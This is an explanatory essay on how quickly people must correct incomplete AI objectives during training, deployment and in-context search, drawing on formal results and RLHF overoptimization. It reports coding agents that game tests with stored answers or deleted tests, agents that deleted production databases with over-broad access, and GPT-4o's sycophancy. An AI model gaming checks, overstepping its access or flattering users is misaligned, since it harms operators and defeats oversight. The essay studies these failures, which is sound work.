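# Training, deployment or in-context search: which speed of AI optimization must human correction of objectives match?

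## What an incomplete objective leaves out, and how people correct it

An AI system works towards an objective, which is a score, reward or written instruction that marks some results as better than others. Its designers rarely write down everything they care about, so the objective stands in for a longer, partly unstated list of what they want. Researchers call this stand-in a *proxy objective*. A system that optimizes its proxy hard enough can use up things the proxy leaves out. The usual remedy is for people to watch the results and amend the objective as they find gaps.

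Correcting an incomplete objective takes time, and whether it takes too long depends on how fast the system optimizes in the meantime. Training changes a model's parameters, while a deployed system takes actions that change the world. Within a single task, the system can also draft and compare many options before choosing one. Economists have long studied the same underlying problem in contracts that cannot cover every eventuality. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) similarly treats the designer as a principal with wishes and the machine as an agent with incomplete instructions.

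### A coding agent and its test suite

A coding agent illustrates the problem. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes such an agent as a large language model, which takes in text and returns text, and a *harness*, the ordinary program around the model. The model's reply may contain a command, such as one to open a file or run a test. The harness carries out the command, adds the output to the text so far and queries the model again. This loop ends when a reply contains no command.

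Suppose an online shop asks such an agent to fix a fault that charges some customers the wrong delivery fee. The shop has fifty automated tests, each of which runs the checkout code on a known order and compares the resulting fee with the right one. The agent's score is the share of tests that pass. The shop's staff also want code that the next programmer can read and change, and they want the agent to leave the production data, the live records of customers and orders, alone. The score measures neither.

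Test scores are a natural objective because a computer can produce them without human judgement. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) observe in *SpecBench* that agents now write more code than developers can review, which leaves the test suite as the main check. But OpenAI has pointed out that tests in open-source projects tend to check one specific change, so they can be too strict for other solutions to the same problem.

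Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe this situation with a simple mathematical model. The state of the world is a list of L attributes, and people's utility rises with each of them. The proxy depends on only J of these attributes, where J is less than L, and the rest are "unmentioned". In the shop, L is three (a correct fee, readable code, intact data) and J is one. A constraint prevents all the attributes from rising forever, so gains in the mentioned attribute eventually require losses in the unmentioned ones. Under conditions they specify, optimizing any fixed incomplete proxy without limit leaves people worse off than they were before switching the machine on.

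An *omission* is one of those unmentioned variables. A system *exploits* an omission when it raises the proxy score by making the omitted variable worse. For instance, it might patch the fee calculation with forty tangled rules that give the right fees but that no programmer will dare to change. *Reward hacking* is a different fault, in which a system gets a high score without achieving what the score's designers meant to measure. An agent that recognises the fifty test orders and returns stored fees has hacked its reward, since it may still get the fee wrong on the next real order.

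Some papers define reward hacking more strictly. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy *unhackable* if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. Across all policies (rules that assign probabilities to actions), a proxy and a true reward meet that standard only if one of them is constant. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a threshold that suits the study of a particular system, under which hacking occurs when a policy tuned to the proxy earns less true reward than the policy it started from. By that standard, an agent that fixes many more faults than before but writes slightly worse code may exploit an omission in its objective without hacking.

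The gap can also arise without a numerical reward. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) treats a user's prompt as a lossy projection of the user's intent, so unstated requirements create the same gap in everyday use that an incomplete reward creates in training.

### How much a passing test can miss

Evidence suggests that leaving readable code out of an objective matters, though how much is uncertain. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed, even after METR adjusted for their strictness (they accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that the projects had actually adopted). Some rejected patches were badly written, some broke other code, and some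 did not fix the fault at all. The finding bears directly on how much a passing test can miss, but METR warns against reading it as a limit on the agents' ability, because they had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest model in the sample dates from 2025.

Unreadable code burdens whoever has to change it later. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) began each trial with two versions of the same code, one written by a person and one by an agent, that both passed the existing tests. An agent then tried to make the same further change to each. In twelve of sixteen combinations of model and benchmark, it succeeded less often on the agent-written version, by as much as 13.1 percentage points. Standard measures of code complexity mostly failed to explain the gap. Small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors explained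 it better, so adding an off-the-shelf maintainability score to the objective may not repair it.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, reach a milder conclusion. They ran agents through chains of three maintenance tasks, starting the later tasks once from the developers' earlier changes and once from the agent's own. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer later tasks on their own history, but the loss came mainly from cases where the inherited code already failed tests from earlier tasks. Where the code passed all of those tests and the next task still needed doing, the disadvantage disappeared, with an estimated difference of 2.7 points in favour of the agents' own history (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1). This suggests the shop could recover much of what it is missing by rerunning every old test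 after every change. However, the projects were small, with a median of 1,744 lines of Python, whereas Patel and colleagues saw their largest drop on a benchmark of longer changes across several files, so both findings may hold. Neither study had people do the later work, so how well human programmers could work with the code remains unknown.

### The same agent fails in three ways

Training works on the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its replies. In reinforcement learning, the kind of training that uses scores, a program presents a task, collects attempts from the model and scores them. It then calculates, for every weight, which small change would make high-scoring attempts more likely. Those directions together form the *gradient*, and a *gradient update* moves all the weights one small step along it:

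θ_new = θ_old + η · ∇S(θ_old)

θ stands for the weights, S for the model's expected score and η for the step size. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the same cycle of rating ChatGPT's responses and then making the higher-rated ones more likely.

Suppose one in a hundred attempts at the delivery-fee task uses stored answers and passes all fifty tests. The update makes this trick more likely because, as Gui explains, training reinforces whatever satisfies the reward, whether or not it is a real solution. Deleting a failing test can earn the same reinforcement. After many updates, the model will carry this tendency to every shop that uses it. No customer has lost anything yet. Only the weights have changed, and an engineer will not spot the trick by looking through billions of numbers. The average score is easy to watch, but it rises in the same way whether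 the model is getting better at fixing code or at faking fixes. Reading the attempts themselves reveals more.

A *deployed action* is a command that affects the real world, such as overwriting a live file, sending an email or calling a cloud provider, whether or not the company has released the agent as a product. Suppose three of the fifty tests fail because the shop's database holds some old orders in an odd format, and the agent's password happens to open that database. The agent deletes the old orders with one command, and all fifty tests pass. The records are lost without any change to the model's weights. Unless the harness holds risky commands until a person approves them, staff can learn of the deletion only afterwards, from the command log or from customers.

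Real agents have done comparable damage even when no test score was at stake. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when changes to production systems were barred, and wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives. In April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software firm, along with its backups. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* gives the founder's account, in which the agent was working in a staging environment, a separate area for trials. It ran into a problem with credentials and used an access token with far broader powers than the token's purpose required. It then deleted the data with a single call, which needed no confirmation.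 Whether an agent is deployed therefore depends on what its commands can reach, not on what its operators call the environment.

During *in-context search*, an agent drafts several plans, compares them and refines the best. This happens within an *episode*, which is one continuous attempt at a task from instruction to final result. The drafts exist only in the text the model is working from, so the search can leave both the model's weights and the world unchanged. A *search step* produces, scores or improves one candidate plan.

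Selection can turn a rare bad plan into the usual outcome. Suppose one draft in twenty relies on stored answers and is expected to pass fifty tests, while the others are expected to pass about forty-seven. An agent that writes a single draft will rely on stored answers 5% of the time. If it writes twenty independent drafts and keeps the highest-scoring one, that probability rises to 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With sixty drafts, it is about 95%. The model's weights are the same in every case. Zhao and colleagues recorded a search of this kind that chose a table of memorised test answers over a genuine compiler because the table scored higher.

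During in-context search, a person can read the winning plan before the agent acts on it, and the losing plans too if the harness keeps them. Coding agents usually support this with separate modes for planning and acting. Gui describes *plan mode* as one where the agent may inspect the code but must not modify it, while in *act mode* it edits files and runs programs. Planning and acting overlap when a search has to run each candidate to score it, since running code is an action. Preventing outside effects before a person has reviewed the plan then depends on how well the test environment is isolated.

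### From noticing a fault to putting a change into effect

People correct an objective in four stages. Someone notices that something is wrong, traces the cause, decides on a change and puts it into effect. These stages form a *correction loop* when repeated. The *revision delay* is the time, or the number of optimization steps, from the start of an exploitation until a correction takes effect.

When a customer complains about a fee, the shop's staff learn that there is a problem, but they cannot tell from the complaint alone whether it came from a trick learned in training, a reckless command or a bad plan that ranked best in a comparison. They have to trace the problem to find out. Deciding on a new objective is harder than it looks, because that objective will have omissions too. Putting it into effect may take one extra line in an instruction or another round of training.

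Drift may also get harder to notice as the work goes on. *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) uses the term *cognitive debt* for a reviewer's gradual loss of understanding of a system when agents change it faster than the reviewer can follow. This makes the reviewer worse at spotting later drift, and the drift they miss reduces their understanding further.

*Stopping* a system means halting it or rolling it back without yet giving it a better objective, while *revising* means changing the objective itself. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person looks at the state of the world at regular intervals and sends the machine either an objective, old or new, or the signal OFF. The person can send OFF knowing only that something is wrong, but must know which attributes matter most now to send a better objective. With better objectives the machine stays useful, provided it does not change the world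 too quickly for people to react. OFF does not undo what the machine has already done. After the deletion at PocketOS, the most recent restore point was months old.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Training had included a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had weakened the signal that held flattery in check. Before the launch, some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but other evaluations and trial users favoured it, and OpenAI made the wrong decision to release it.

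OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April, and by Sunday the fault was clear. Late that night staff made a small change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, without changing the model's weights. On Monday they began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists changes to its training techniques among the steps beyond the rollback. The rollback was complete about five days after the release began, but revising the training took longer, and on 2 May the company was still working to understand fully what had gone wrong.

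A five-day delay in human correction is far too slow for an agent that can delete a database in nine seconds. The same delay is only inconvenient if the agent must wait for approval before acting. In training, the harm from a delay depends on how many updates run in the meantime, and engineers can stop the updates by pausing the run. The demand that human correction keep pace with AI is therefore meaningless unless it specifies whether the pace is that of training updates, actions or search steps.

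## How fast correction must be: the formal results

How often people must revise an incomplete objective depends on how far the system can move between revisions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell turn this intuition into a theorem. They first work out what happens if nobody revises the objective, and then how much revision prevents that outcome.

### If nobody revises the objective

In the model, a state s = (s₁, …, s_L) gives the level of each of the L attributes, U(s) is people's utility, and the proxy mentions only J of the attributes. The constraint is a scarce resource, such as money or attention. State s uses an amount R(s) of it, and R rises with every attribute. Each attribute also has a minimum level. The system moves the state along a continuous path, and in the long run it pushes the proxy as high as the constraint allows. People know nothing else about the path in advance.

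By Theorem 1, if such a path settles at a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor there. If a coding agent's work had settled while the code was still somewhat readable, the agent could score higher by giving up a little readability and spending the freed effort on passing tests, so the work would not really have settled. The gain in the mentioned attributes may still outweigh the loss in the unmentioned ones if the floor is high enough.

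Theorem 2 gives a condition under which optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually takes utility below any chosen level, provided the floor is set low enough for that proxy and level. The condition is that, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good is *compact*, which loosely means that a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. The condition is also necessary, because where it fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct a proxy and a path along which utility keeps returning to an acceptable level. The theorem applies to every optimization method, so a better algorithm does not help.

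The condition tends to hold when attributes have diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure this with *sensitivity*:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂R/∂sᵢ)

The sensitivity of attribute i is the extra utility that people get from spending one more unit of the scarce resource on it. At first the proxy may direct resources to attributes with high sensitivity, and everyone gains. As those attributes grow, their sensitivity falls, while the sensitivity of the neglected attributes may keep rising. The system does not move resources to the neglected attributes because its objective does not include them.

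### The rate condition

Suppose a person inspects the state every δ units of time and may then send a new proxy or OFF. The question is how small δ has to be.

Proposition 3 shows that frequent correction guarantees no benefit by itself, because no positive δ is small enough. A system that is free to move in any way could raise a mentioned attribute slightly while destroying an enormous amount of an unmentioned one. Its proxy score would rise, but people would be worse off after any interval, however short. The best result that people can guarantee against such a system is zero gain, by sending OFF at once.

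Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell further assume that the system is *efficient*, meaning that it sacrifices an unmentioned attribute only to free resources for the proxy. Formally, no other feasible state scores at least as well on the proxy while changing no attribute by more and at least one by less. They also assume that the utility and constraint functions are smooth, with utility concave and the constraint convex.

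Under these assumptions, Theorem 3 identifies a safe objective for the near future. The person picks the J attributes with the highest sensitivities in the current state and gives the system a proxy that values them as people do. Within some neighbourhood of the current state, any efficient move that raises the proxy then also raises true utility. In the proof, moving resources from less sensitive to more sensitive attributes produces a gain proportional to the distance moved. Treating the sensitivities as fixed, although they shift during the move, produces an error proportional to the square of that distance, so the gain is larger than the error for short enough moves.

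Proposition 4 converts this distance into a speed. If the state never moves faster than ε, then in an interval of length δ it travels at most

distance ≤ ε · δ

Improvement is guaranteed under the *rate condition*, which is that a ball of radius εδ around the current state fits inside the neighbourhood of Theorem 3. At the end of the interval the person looks again, picks the attributes that are now most sensitive and sends a new proxy. They can repeat this until the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive, at which point no choice of J attributes is clearly right. Only the product εδ matters, so a system that runs ten times faster needs revision ten times as often, and slowing the system down works as well as revising more often.

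In the model, a new objective takes effect as soon as the person has seen the state. Real correction loops take longer, because someone has to trace the cause and decide on a change. If these steps add a time ℓ, the objective in force may be based on an observation that is δ + ℓ old, so the ball's radius must be ε(δ + ℓ). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do not make this extension, but it follows from the same arithmetic. Checking a dashboard every minute therefore achieves little if agreeing on a new objective takes a week.

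### What the guarantee assumes

Efficiency is a strong assumption. The agent that deleted PocketOS's production database destroyed far more than it could have gained, so Proposition 3 describes that kind of behaviour better than Proposition 4 does.

The person must also be able to see the state, including the attributes that the proxy leaves out. This is difficult when agents write more code than anyone reviews. The state must change continuously and at a limited speed. And the system must not interfere with revision, for instance by making the proxy harder for people to change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call for this separately because their theorems don't ensure it.

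A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS pointed out that Theorem 3 and Proposition 4 in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper also seem to assume that people know which attributes are most sensitive. The reviewer argued that computing this takes the true utility function and the constraint, and that anyone who had the true utility function could simply use it as the objective. In the model, though, people can convey only a limited number of attributes at a time, however much they know. Ranking what matters most today also takes less knowledge than writing down everything that could ever matter. But the reviewer is right about harder cases, in which people do not realise that they care about something until it is gone, because revising the objective, however often, does not help with an attribute that nobody thinks to rank.

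Another reviewer compared Proposition 4 to gradient descent, where small enough steps along a slope always lead to improvement, even if they follow only the J steepest directions. On this reading, the theorem is less surprising than it looks. The comparison also shows why speed matters, since the slope is a reliable guide only near the point where it was measured.

The result also shows only that continued revision is sufficient under these assumptions, not that it is necessary. Other measures may be sufficient too. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Proposition 2, the system holds constant every attribute the proxy leaves out, so any gain in a suitable proxy is a gain in utility and nobody needs to react in time. Holding constant a large set of things that nobody has listed is difficult, and it may not be desirable. As the first of these reviewers noted, if a growing tree's height is not in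 the proxy, the system has to keep cutting the tree back.

A third possibility is to limit how hard the system optimizes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) supports this with a separate model, which measures how much information about people's true reward goes into the proxy. Unless that amount is astronomical, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes the expected proxy reward causes a catastrophe and does worse than an agent acting on no information at all. Yet for any amount of information, there is some proxy with which a sufficiently constrained agent improves on the present. The rate condition limits how far a system goes before the next revision, whereas this constraint limits how far it goes at all. The result does not specify which proxy to write or how tight the constraint should be.

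Proposition 4 extends across successive intervals because true utility rises in each one. A guarantee that a proxy rises in each interval does not ensure that true utility rises overall. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies a loop that replaces an agent whenever a successor scores higher on a test with a time limit. Suppose the first agent can solve ten tasks, but only two within the limit. Its successor solves eight, three of them in time, and the next solves six, four of them in time. The score rises at each replacement, while the total number of tasks the agent can solve falls from ten to six. The paper recommends keeping the limit short for everyday speed but occasionally re-evaluating with a longer one. In this example, the slower test would reveal a decline that the faster test would miss however often it was run.

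### A recommender, tick by tick

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Utility is the sum of the four, and limited attention imposes the constraint A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

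The starting values and speeds below are invented for illustration, not taken from the paper. The platform begins with A and B at 2.74 each, C at 6 and D at 7. In every *tick*, a unit of time left undefined for now, C and D each lose 1% of their starting value. A and B share the freed resources equally, and no attribute can fall below zero. This system is efficient in the sense of Theorem 3 because it wastes no resources.

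| Tick | A and B, each | C | D | Proxy (A + B) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.74 | 6.00 | 7.00 | 5.48 | 18.48 |
| 20 | 4.77 | 4.80 | 5.60 | 9.55 | 19.95 |
| 23 | 4.98 | 4.62 | 5.39 | 9.96 | 19.97 |
| 58 | 6.52 | 2.52 | 2.94 | 13.04 | 18.50 |
| 100 | 7.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

With these formulas, the sensitivity of an attribute with value x is 1/(2x), so the scarcest attributes are the most sensitive. At the start these are A and B, so they are the right proxy according to Theorem 3. Utility starts at 18.5 and makes most of its gain by tick 10. Shortly after tick 20, C becomes as scarce as A and B, which are then no longer the two most sensitive attributes. Utility still rises slightly, because some of the resources come from the more plentiful D, and peaks at 20.0 near tick 23. It is back to 18.5 by about tick 58 and down to 14.1 at tick 100. The proxy rises throughout,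 so someone who watches only the proxy would not see the decline.

Near tick 20, a person who can see all four attributes should send OFF. Three attributes are then almost tied, so no pair is clearly the best proxy, and little is left to gain. The best feasible state, with all four attributes at 5, is worth 20.

The rate condition is stricter than this path suggests. The system moves fastest at the start, at about 0.24 units per tick, and the nearest state in which C is as sensitive as A or B is about 2.3 units away. Nine ticks between revisions are safe, but ten are not guaranteed to be. After nine ticks, the distance to the nearest such state has shrunk to about 1.1 units, which allows fewer than seven more ticks even though the system has slowed. The permitted interval shrinks to zero as tick 20 approaches. The condition is this strict because it also covers a system that moves straight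 toward the nearest such state, whereas this one takes a longer route.

How quickly people must act depends on what a tick is. If a tick is a gradient step, the attributes describe what the recommender would do if the company released it. The first revision is due within nine updates, but engineers can pause training at that point and think for a month. If a tick is an hour of live operation, they have nine hours for the first revision and less than a day before the proxy goes wrong. The platform would be back where it started after two days and ten hours and would reach its lowest point after a little over four days, before a correction as slow as OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o would be complete. If a tick is a second, people have twenty seconds, too little time to notice a fault, trace it and decide what to do.

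Late correction can be harder in practice than in this example, where the losses are reversible. At tick 58, a person could still make C and D the proxy, and resources would flow back to them. But a community that has left the platform may not return so easily, and deleted records can't be recovered without a backup.

### The price of retraining late

In 2021, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined a situation as *low-stakes* if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions, and only the average over a long period matters. Errors are then acceptable as long as training removes them before they add up. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, restate this condition using two quantities. ρ is the largest loss of utility that any single decision can cause, and k is the latency of retraining, measured as the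 number of decisions the system makes before training catches up with the data. The stakes are low if ρk, roughly the damage that can occur before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

In a low-stakes setting the aim is to keep the total loss over T decisions, compared with a system that does what people want, within

O(ρ · k · √T)

The O means "up to a constant factor". Since √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision shrinks as the system runs longer.

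Christiano's argument for the bound begins with a system that makes every decision as people would want. He then replaces those decisions with the real system's decisions, one at a time, from first to last. Each replacement adds at most ρ to the loss, and these additions sum to the total loss. The remaining step is to show that the system learns fast enough for most of the additions to be small. This is a standard problem in *online learning*, the study of algorithms that make decisions while they learn.

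Suppose the online shop lets an agent set its delivery fees. A wrong fee costs at most £1, the agent retrains after every 100 decisions, and the unknown constant is 1. Over a million decisions, the bound is 1 × 100 × 1,000, or £100,000, which is 10p per decision. Without any learning, the loss could reach £1 million. Over the first 10,000 decisions, the bound is £10,000, the same as the loss if every fee were wrong. The bound is lower than that loss only once T exceeds k². If one decision in a million could wipe the order records at a cost of £50,000, the bound over a million decisions rises to £5 billion, because ρ is the cost of the worst decision, even though the others still cost at most £1 each.

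Christiano's formula also gives a looser bound than necessary. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) reports that, for a fixed delay, the best achievable loss grows with √(T(d + 1)), where d is the number of rounds by which feedback is late. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) derives a rate of the same form. Since k corresponds to d + 1, the loss should grow with the square root of k instead of k itself where these results apply. The shop's loss would fall from £100,000 to £10,000, and a delay four times as long would double the loss.

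All these rates assume that the loss is *convex*, or shaped like a bowl, so every downhill step leads towards the same lowest point and an algorithm cannot get stuck somewhere worse. The loss of a neural network has many valleys, and no comparable proof exists. Christiano concedes this and offers a heuristic argument instead. If training fails to find the best network, that limits the well-behaved system and the badly behaved one alike, so the fair comparison is with the best system that training could find. He adds that any satisfactory approach to alignment already has to show that a well-behaved system is not much harder to find than a badly behaved one. He considers the experiments he knows of consistent with this picture and says contrary evidence would change his mind. The argument is plausible, but it rests on a claim about training that someone would have to establish for each kind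 of system.

Christiano also assumes a perfect objective, one that scores every decision by its true effect on what people want. So k measures how long the model takes to catch up with a correct objective and excludes the time people take to repair an incorrect one. If the shop's objective leaves out readable code, hourly retraining will still teach the agent to neglect readability. Christiano's condition and the rate condition therefore cover different delays, and a system with an incomplete objective is subject to both.

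To show how a developer might try to keep ρk small, Buhl and colleagues sketch a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, for an agent that does AI research inside a company. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as twelve hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The isolation and the resets limit the harm any one action can do. A debate between AI systems evaluates every action, and the developers retrain the agent every k steps. Because the finished paper can do more harm than a single step, a separately trained checker has to approve it in every one of several debates, not just on average. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that individually harmless errors might still do damage together. Whether real deployments are low-stakes is disputed.

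A result in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also shows why averages can mislead. The paper analyses a controller that adjusts itself after each loss it observes to keep the average loss near a chosen target. If reports of losses arrive up to D rounds late, the delay adds a term proportional to D/(t + 1) to the bound on the average loss, where t is the number of rounds. After 10,000 rounds, a delay of 100 rounds adds about 1% of the bound's constant. This is reassuring if each loss is minor, such as a wrong delivery fee, but it doesn't help a firm that loses its only database in the third round.

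### Who has to anticipate whom

In the results so far, the system pursues its objective and people react to what it does. Research on *strategic classification*, which studies rules that others try to game, treats the two sides more evenly. For example, a bank may lend according to credit scores, and applicants may open extra credit cards to raise theirs. The usual model has a leader who sets a rule and a follower who responds to it. A wise leader chooses the rule that will work best after the follower responds.

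Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that the order of play depends on how often each side updates. A side that updates much more often than the other can settle on its best response between the other's moves. The slower side then has to choose its moves with that response in mind, which makes it the leader. For example, if a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers write emails that get past it, so the filter's designer leads. If the filter retrains every couple of hours while spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers have to plan for how the filter will look after it has adapted to them, so they lead. Ride-sharing drivers have exploited a fast algorithm in this way by logging off together to trigger higher fares and then logging back on.

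When both sides learn as they go and the rule-setter is much faster, their average losses approach those of the game in which the other side leads (Theorem 3.6). When the rule-setter is slower, it can still learn to lead well by trying out rules and observing the response to each (Theorem 3.1), but this takes many trials. The bound on its accumulated excess loss over T rules grows with T^(3/4) and with the square root of the number of adjustable parameters. After 10,000 rules, T^(3/4) is 1,000, compared with 100 for √T. An organisation that revises an objective once a month would need more than 800 years to try 10,000 rules.

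A side can do better by adapting more slowly than the other. In one case that Zrnic and colleagues solve exactly, the rule-setter predicts an outcome from features that others can shift by up to a budget B. With B = 2 and a true effect of size 1, the rule-setter's loss above unavoidable noise is 0.4 if it is slower and so leads, and 0.25 if it is faster and follows. The others also do better when they lead. They shift their features by only 1 instead of 2, because they know a larger shift would make a fast rule-setter stop relying on the features.

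Zrnic and colleagues study people who respond to a classifier, so applying this to AI objectives is an inference. The natural translation is to treat the people who write an objective as the rule-setter and the AI system as the side that responds. People who revise more slowly than the system optimizes are then leaders, even if they don't want to be. They cannot wait to see the response before fixing the objective, because the system will already have made full use of the old one. They have to choose an objective that still gives acceptable results after the system has exploited it as much as it can. If the shop can rewrite its tests only once a month, it would do better to draw fresh orders for every run than to reuse the same fifty known orders, so that the agent gains nothing by storing the answers.

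The translation is weaker when an objective omits something, because the rule-setter in the theorems can measure its own loss after each response, while people may not measure what they are losing. For example, a slow reviser who doesn't measure whether code is readable will learn thoroughly how to steer towards unreadable code.

Fast revision brings a different risk, which is that a system could learn to act in ways that prompt corrections it benefits from, as the drivers did with the fares. But this requires the system to optimize over several revisions, so an agent whose rewards stop at the end of each task is less likely to develop such behaviour.

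### A clock without a unit

None of these results specifies which real process its unit of time refers to. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call their variable time, but their recommender chart measures it in optimizer iterations, and they explain the rate condition in terms of how long humans take to react. Christiano counts decisions, Zrnic and colleagues count updates by either side, and *The Self-Improvement Problem* counts accepted replacements in its loop. A two-day delay may therefore include no training updates, if engineers have paused the run, but thousands of actions by a deployed copy of the model. The theorems apply to each process separately, with a different ε, k or update frequency, and someone has to measure these values before using a theorem to determine how fast correction must be.

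In-context search fits the rate condition least well. Proposition 4 relies on a path that passes through every state between the start and the end, so that a person who checks often enough will see a bad state approaching. A system that compares finished plans and keeps the highest-scoring one does not follow such a path. In the recommender example, it could choose a plan that leads to the state at tick 100, where diversity and well-being are zero, because that plan has the highest proxy score. That state is about 11 units from the start, nearly five times the safe distance of 2.3. If the system carried out the plan in one step, a person could not intervene at tick 20, and no positive δ would satisfy the condition. A person would have to reject the plan before the system acted on it.

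## Correcting the objective during training

Engineers can pause a training run between any two gradient updates, so people seem able to keep pace with training however slowly they work. The relevant measure is therefore *optimization distance* (how far the updates have moved the model from its starting point) rather than hours. But pausing helps only if someone knows when to pause, and a training run gives few signs of that.

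### One turn of the loop

Suppose the company that supplies the online shop's coding agent wants the agent to write readable code. The tests don't measure readability, so the company uses *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which turns human judgements into a score. The engineers first sample outputs by having the agent write two fixes for each of several thousand faults. Programmers read each pair and choose the fix they prefer. The engineers then fit a *reward model*, a second neural network that takes in a fix and returns a number r. The usual formula links these numbers to the programmers' choices:

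P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

A fix that scores one point higher than the alternative should be chosen 73% of the time. Fitting means adjusting the reward model until its predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

Next, the engineers train the agent to produce fixes that the reward model scores highly. This stage can run for thousands of updates without anyone reading the agent's code. Suppose the programmers tended to prefer fixes with explanatory comments. The reward model picks up that preference, and after enough updates the agent adds excessive comments to every line. Someone has to notice this, halt the run and trace the fault to the reward model. The programmers then judge new pairs that include over-commented fixes, and the engineers refit the reward model. Training resumes from the current weights or from a *checkpoint*, a copy of the weights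 saved earlier.

Programmers judge outputs by picking the better of two fixes, which they can do without knowing how the reward model works. Engineers revise the grader itself, for example when they discover that the reward model overrates comments. They have to diagnose the fault first, but the revision changes the score of every later fix. When the grader is a program, such as the shop's fifty tests, nobody judges individual outputs, and engineers correct the objective by rewriting the program. Their workload then depends on how many graders there are and how many faults each one has, not on how many outputs the graders score.

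### Judging while the model learns

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed how little human judgement such a loop can need and how much the timing matters. They trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and usually picked the better one within three to five seconds. Meanwhile, the agent kept learning and a program kept refitting the reward model in parallel. With 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true score. The games took 5,500 comparisons and gave more mixed results. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environment, and about 5,000 labels cost roughly $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

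In a further test with simulated judges, Christiano and colleagues gathered all the labels at the start of training. As the agent improved, it reached situations that the early clips had not covered, and the reward model captured only part of the true score. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it repeated the same volley endlessly. The normal procedure avoided this by spreading the labels through training and tying their rate to the number of steps completed, so that the rate halved each time the number of steps doubled.

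These tasks are unusually easy for people to judge, since anyone can see within seconds that a robot has fallen over. But if a programmer needs ten minutes to compare two fixes, 5,500 comparisons take more than 900 hours. Pausing the training run gives people time to do that work but delays the release.

### How far a policy can move before the true score falls

To decide when the next judgements are due, engineers need to measure how far the policy has moved. They usually use the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the current policy π and the starting policy π₀:

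KL = average of log(π(output) / π₀(output)) over the outputs of π

If every output is a hundred times as likely as it was at the start, the KL divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms. The optimization distance, d, is the square root of the KL divergence.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens to the true score as d grows. Enough human labels would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which Gao and colleagues used to train and check proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score. In some runs they used reinforcement learning, and in others *best-of-n sampling*, where the model writes n answers and the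 proxy picks the one it scores highest. With both methods the gold score rose and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Two formulas describe the gold score:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the improvement over the starting policy. The constant α determines the early gain, and β determines the later loss. Their values differ between the methods. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

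Each curve peaks where its slope is zero:

Best-of-n: α − 2βd = 0, so d = α / (2β)

Reinforcement learning: α − β log d − β = 0, so d = exp(α/β − 1)

The whole gain has disappeared when R returns to zero, which happens at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at e times the peak distance (about 2.7 times) for reinforcement learning. With invented values of α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, the gain from a reinforcement-learning run peaks at 2.2 when d = 7.4 and is back to zero at d = 20.

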